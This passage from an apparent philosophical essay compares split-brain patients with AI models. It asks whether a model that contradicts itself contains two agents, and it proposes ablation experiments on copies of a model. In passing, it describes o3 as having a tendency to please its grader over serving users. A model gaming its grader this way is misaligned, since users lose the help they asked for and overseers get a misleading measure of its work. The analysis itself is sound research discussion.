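Cases of conflict between the hands are mainly a warning against inferring several agents from competing goals. A patient's hands can work against each other whether or not there are two agents, so an AI model doesn't contain two agents just because it contradicts itself or favors its grader over its users.

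The comparison is otherwise weaker. Cutting the corpus callosum separates two physically distinct parts of the brain. *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) quotes a classic description in which each half of a split brain has "its own separate chain of memories". Nobody has found a similar boundary in o3 between a part that pleases the grader and a part that serves users, and the two tendencies may rely on mostly the same machinery. Engineers could build such a boundary, though. The memory model in that paper has two subsystems, each with its own learning process and memories.

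Two agents in a patient would have good reasons to cooperate because they would share a body. An AI model has no body. Two processes in a model would share its output, but one could fully achieve its goal while the other achieved nothing. They would have less reason to cooperate, so a lack of conflict in a model would be somewhat better evidence against a second agent than it is in a patient.

Copying a model has no human equivalent. If a model contained two agents, 17 copies might contain 34, or only two if agents with the same goals count as one. But copying also allows experiments that nobody could do on a patient. Højmark and colleagues gave identical copies opposite beliefs. Researchers could also try to remove one suspected agent from one copy and the other from a second copy. They could then see whether each edited model still pursued its remaining goal and found new ways to reach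 it.

That would test Schechter's requirement that each system could think without the other. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because a person can lose either hemisphere and still think, yet few people conclude from this that an intact brain contains two people.
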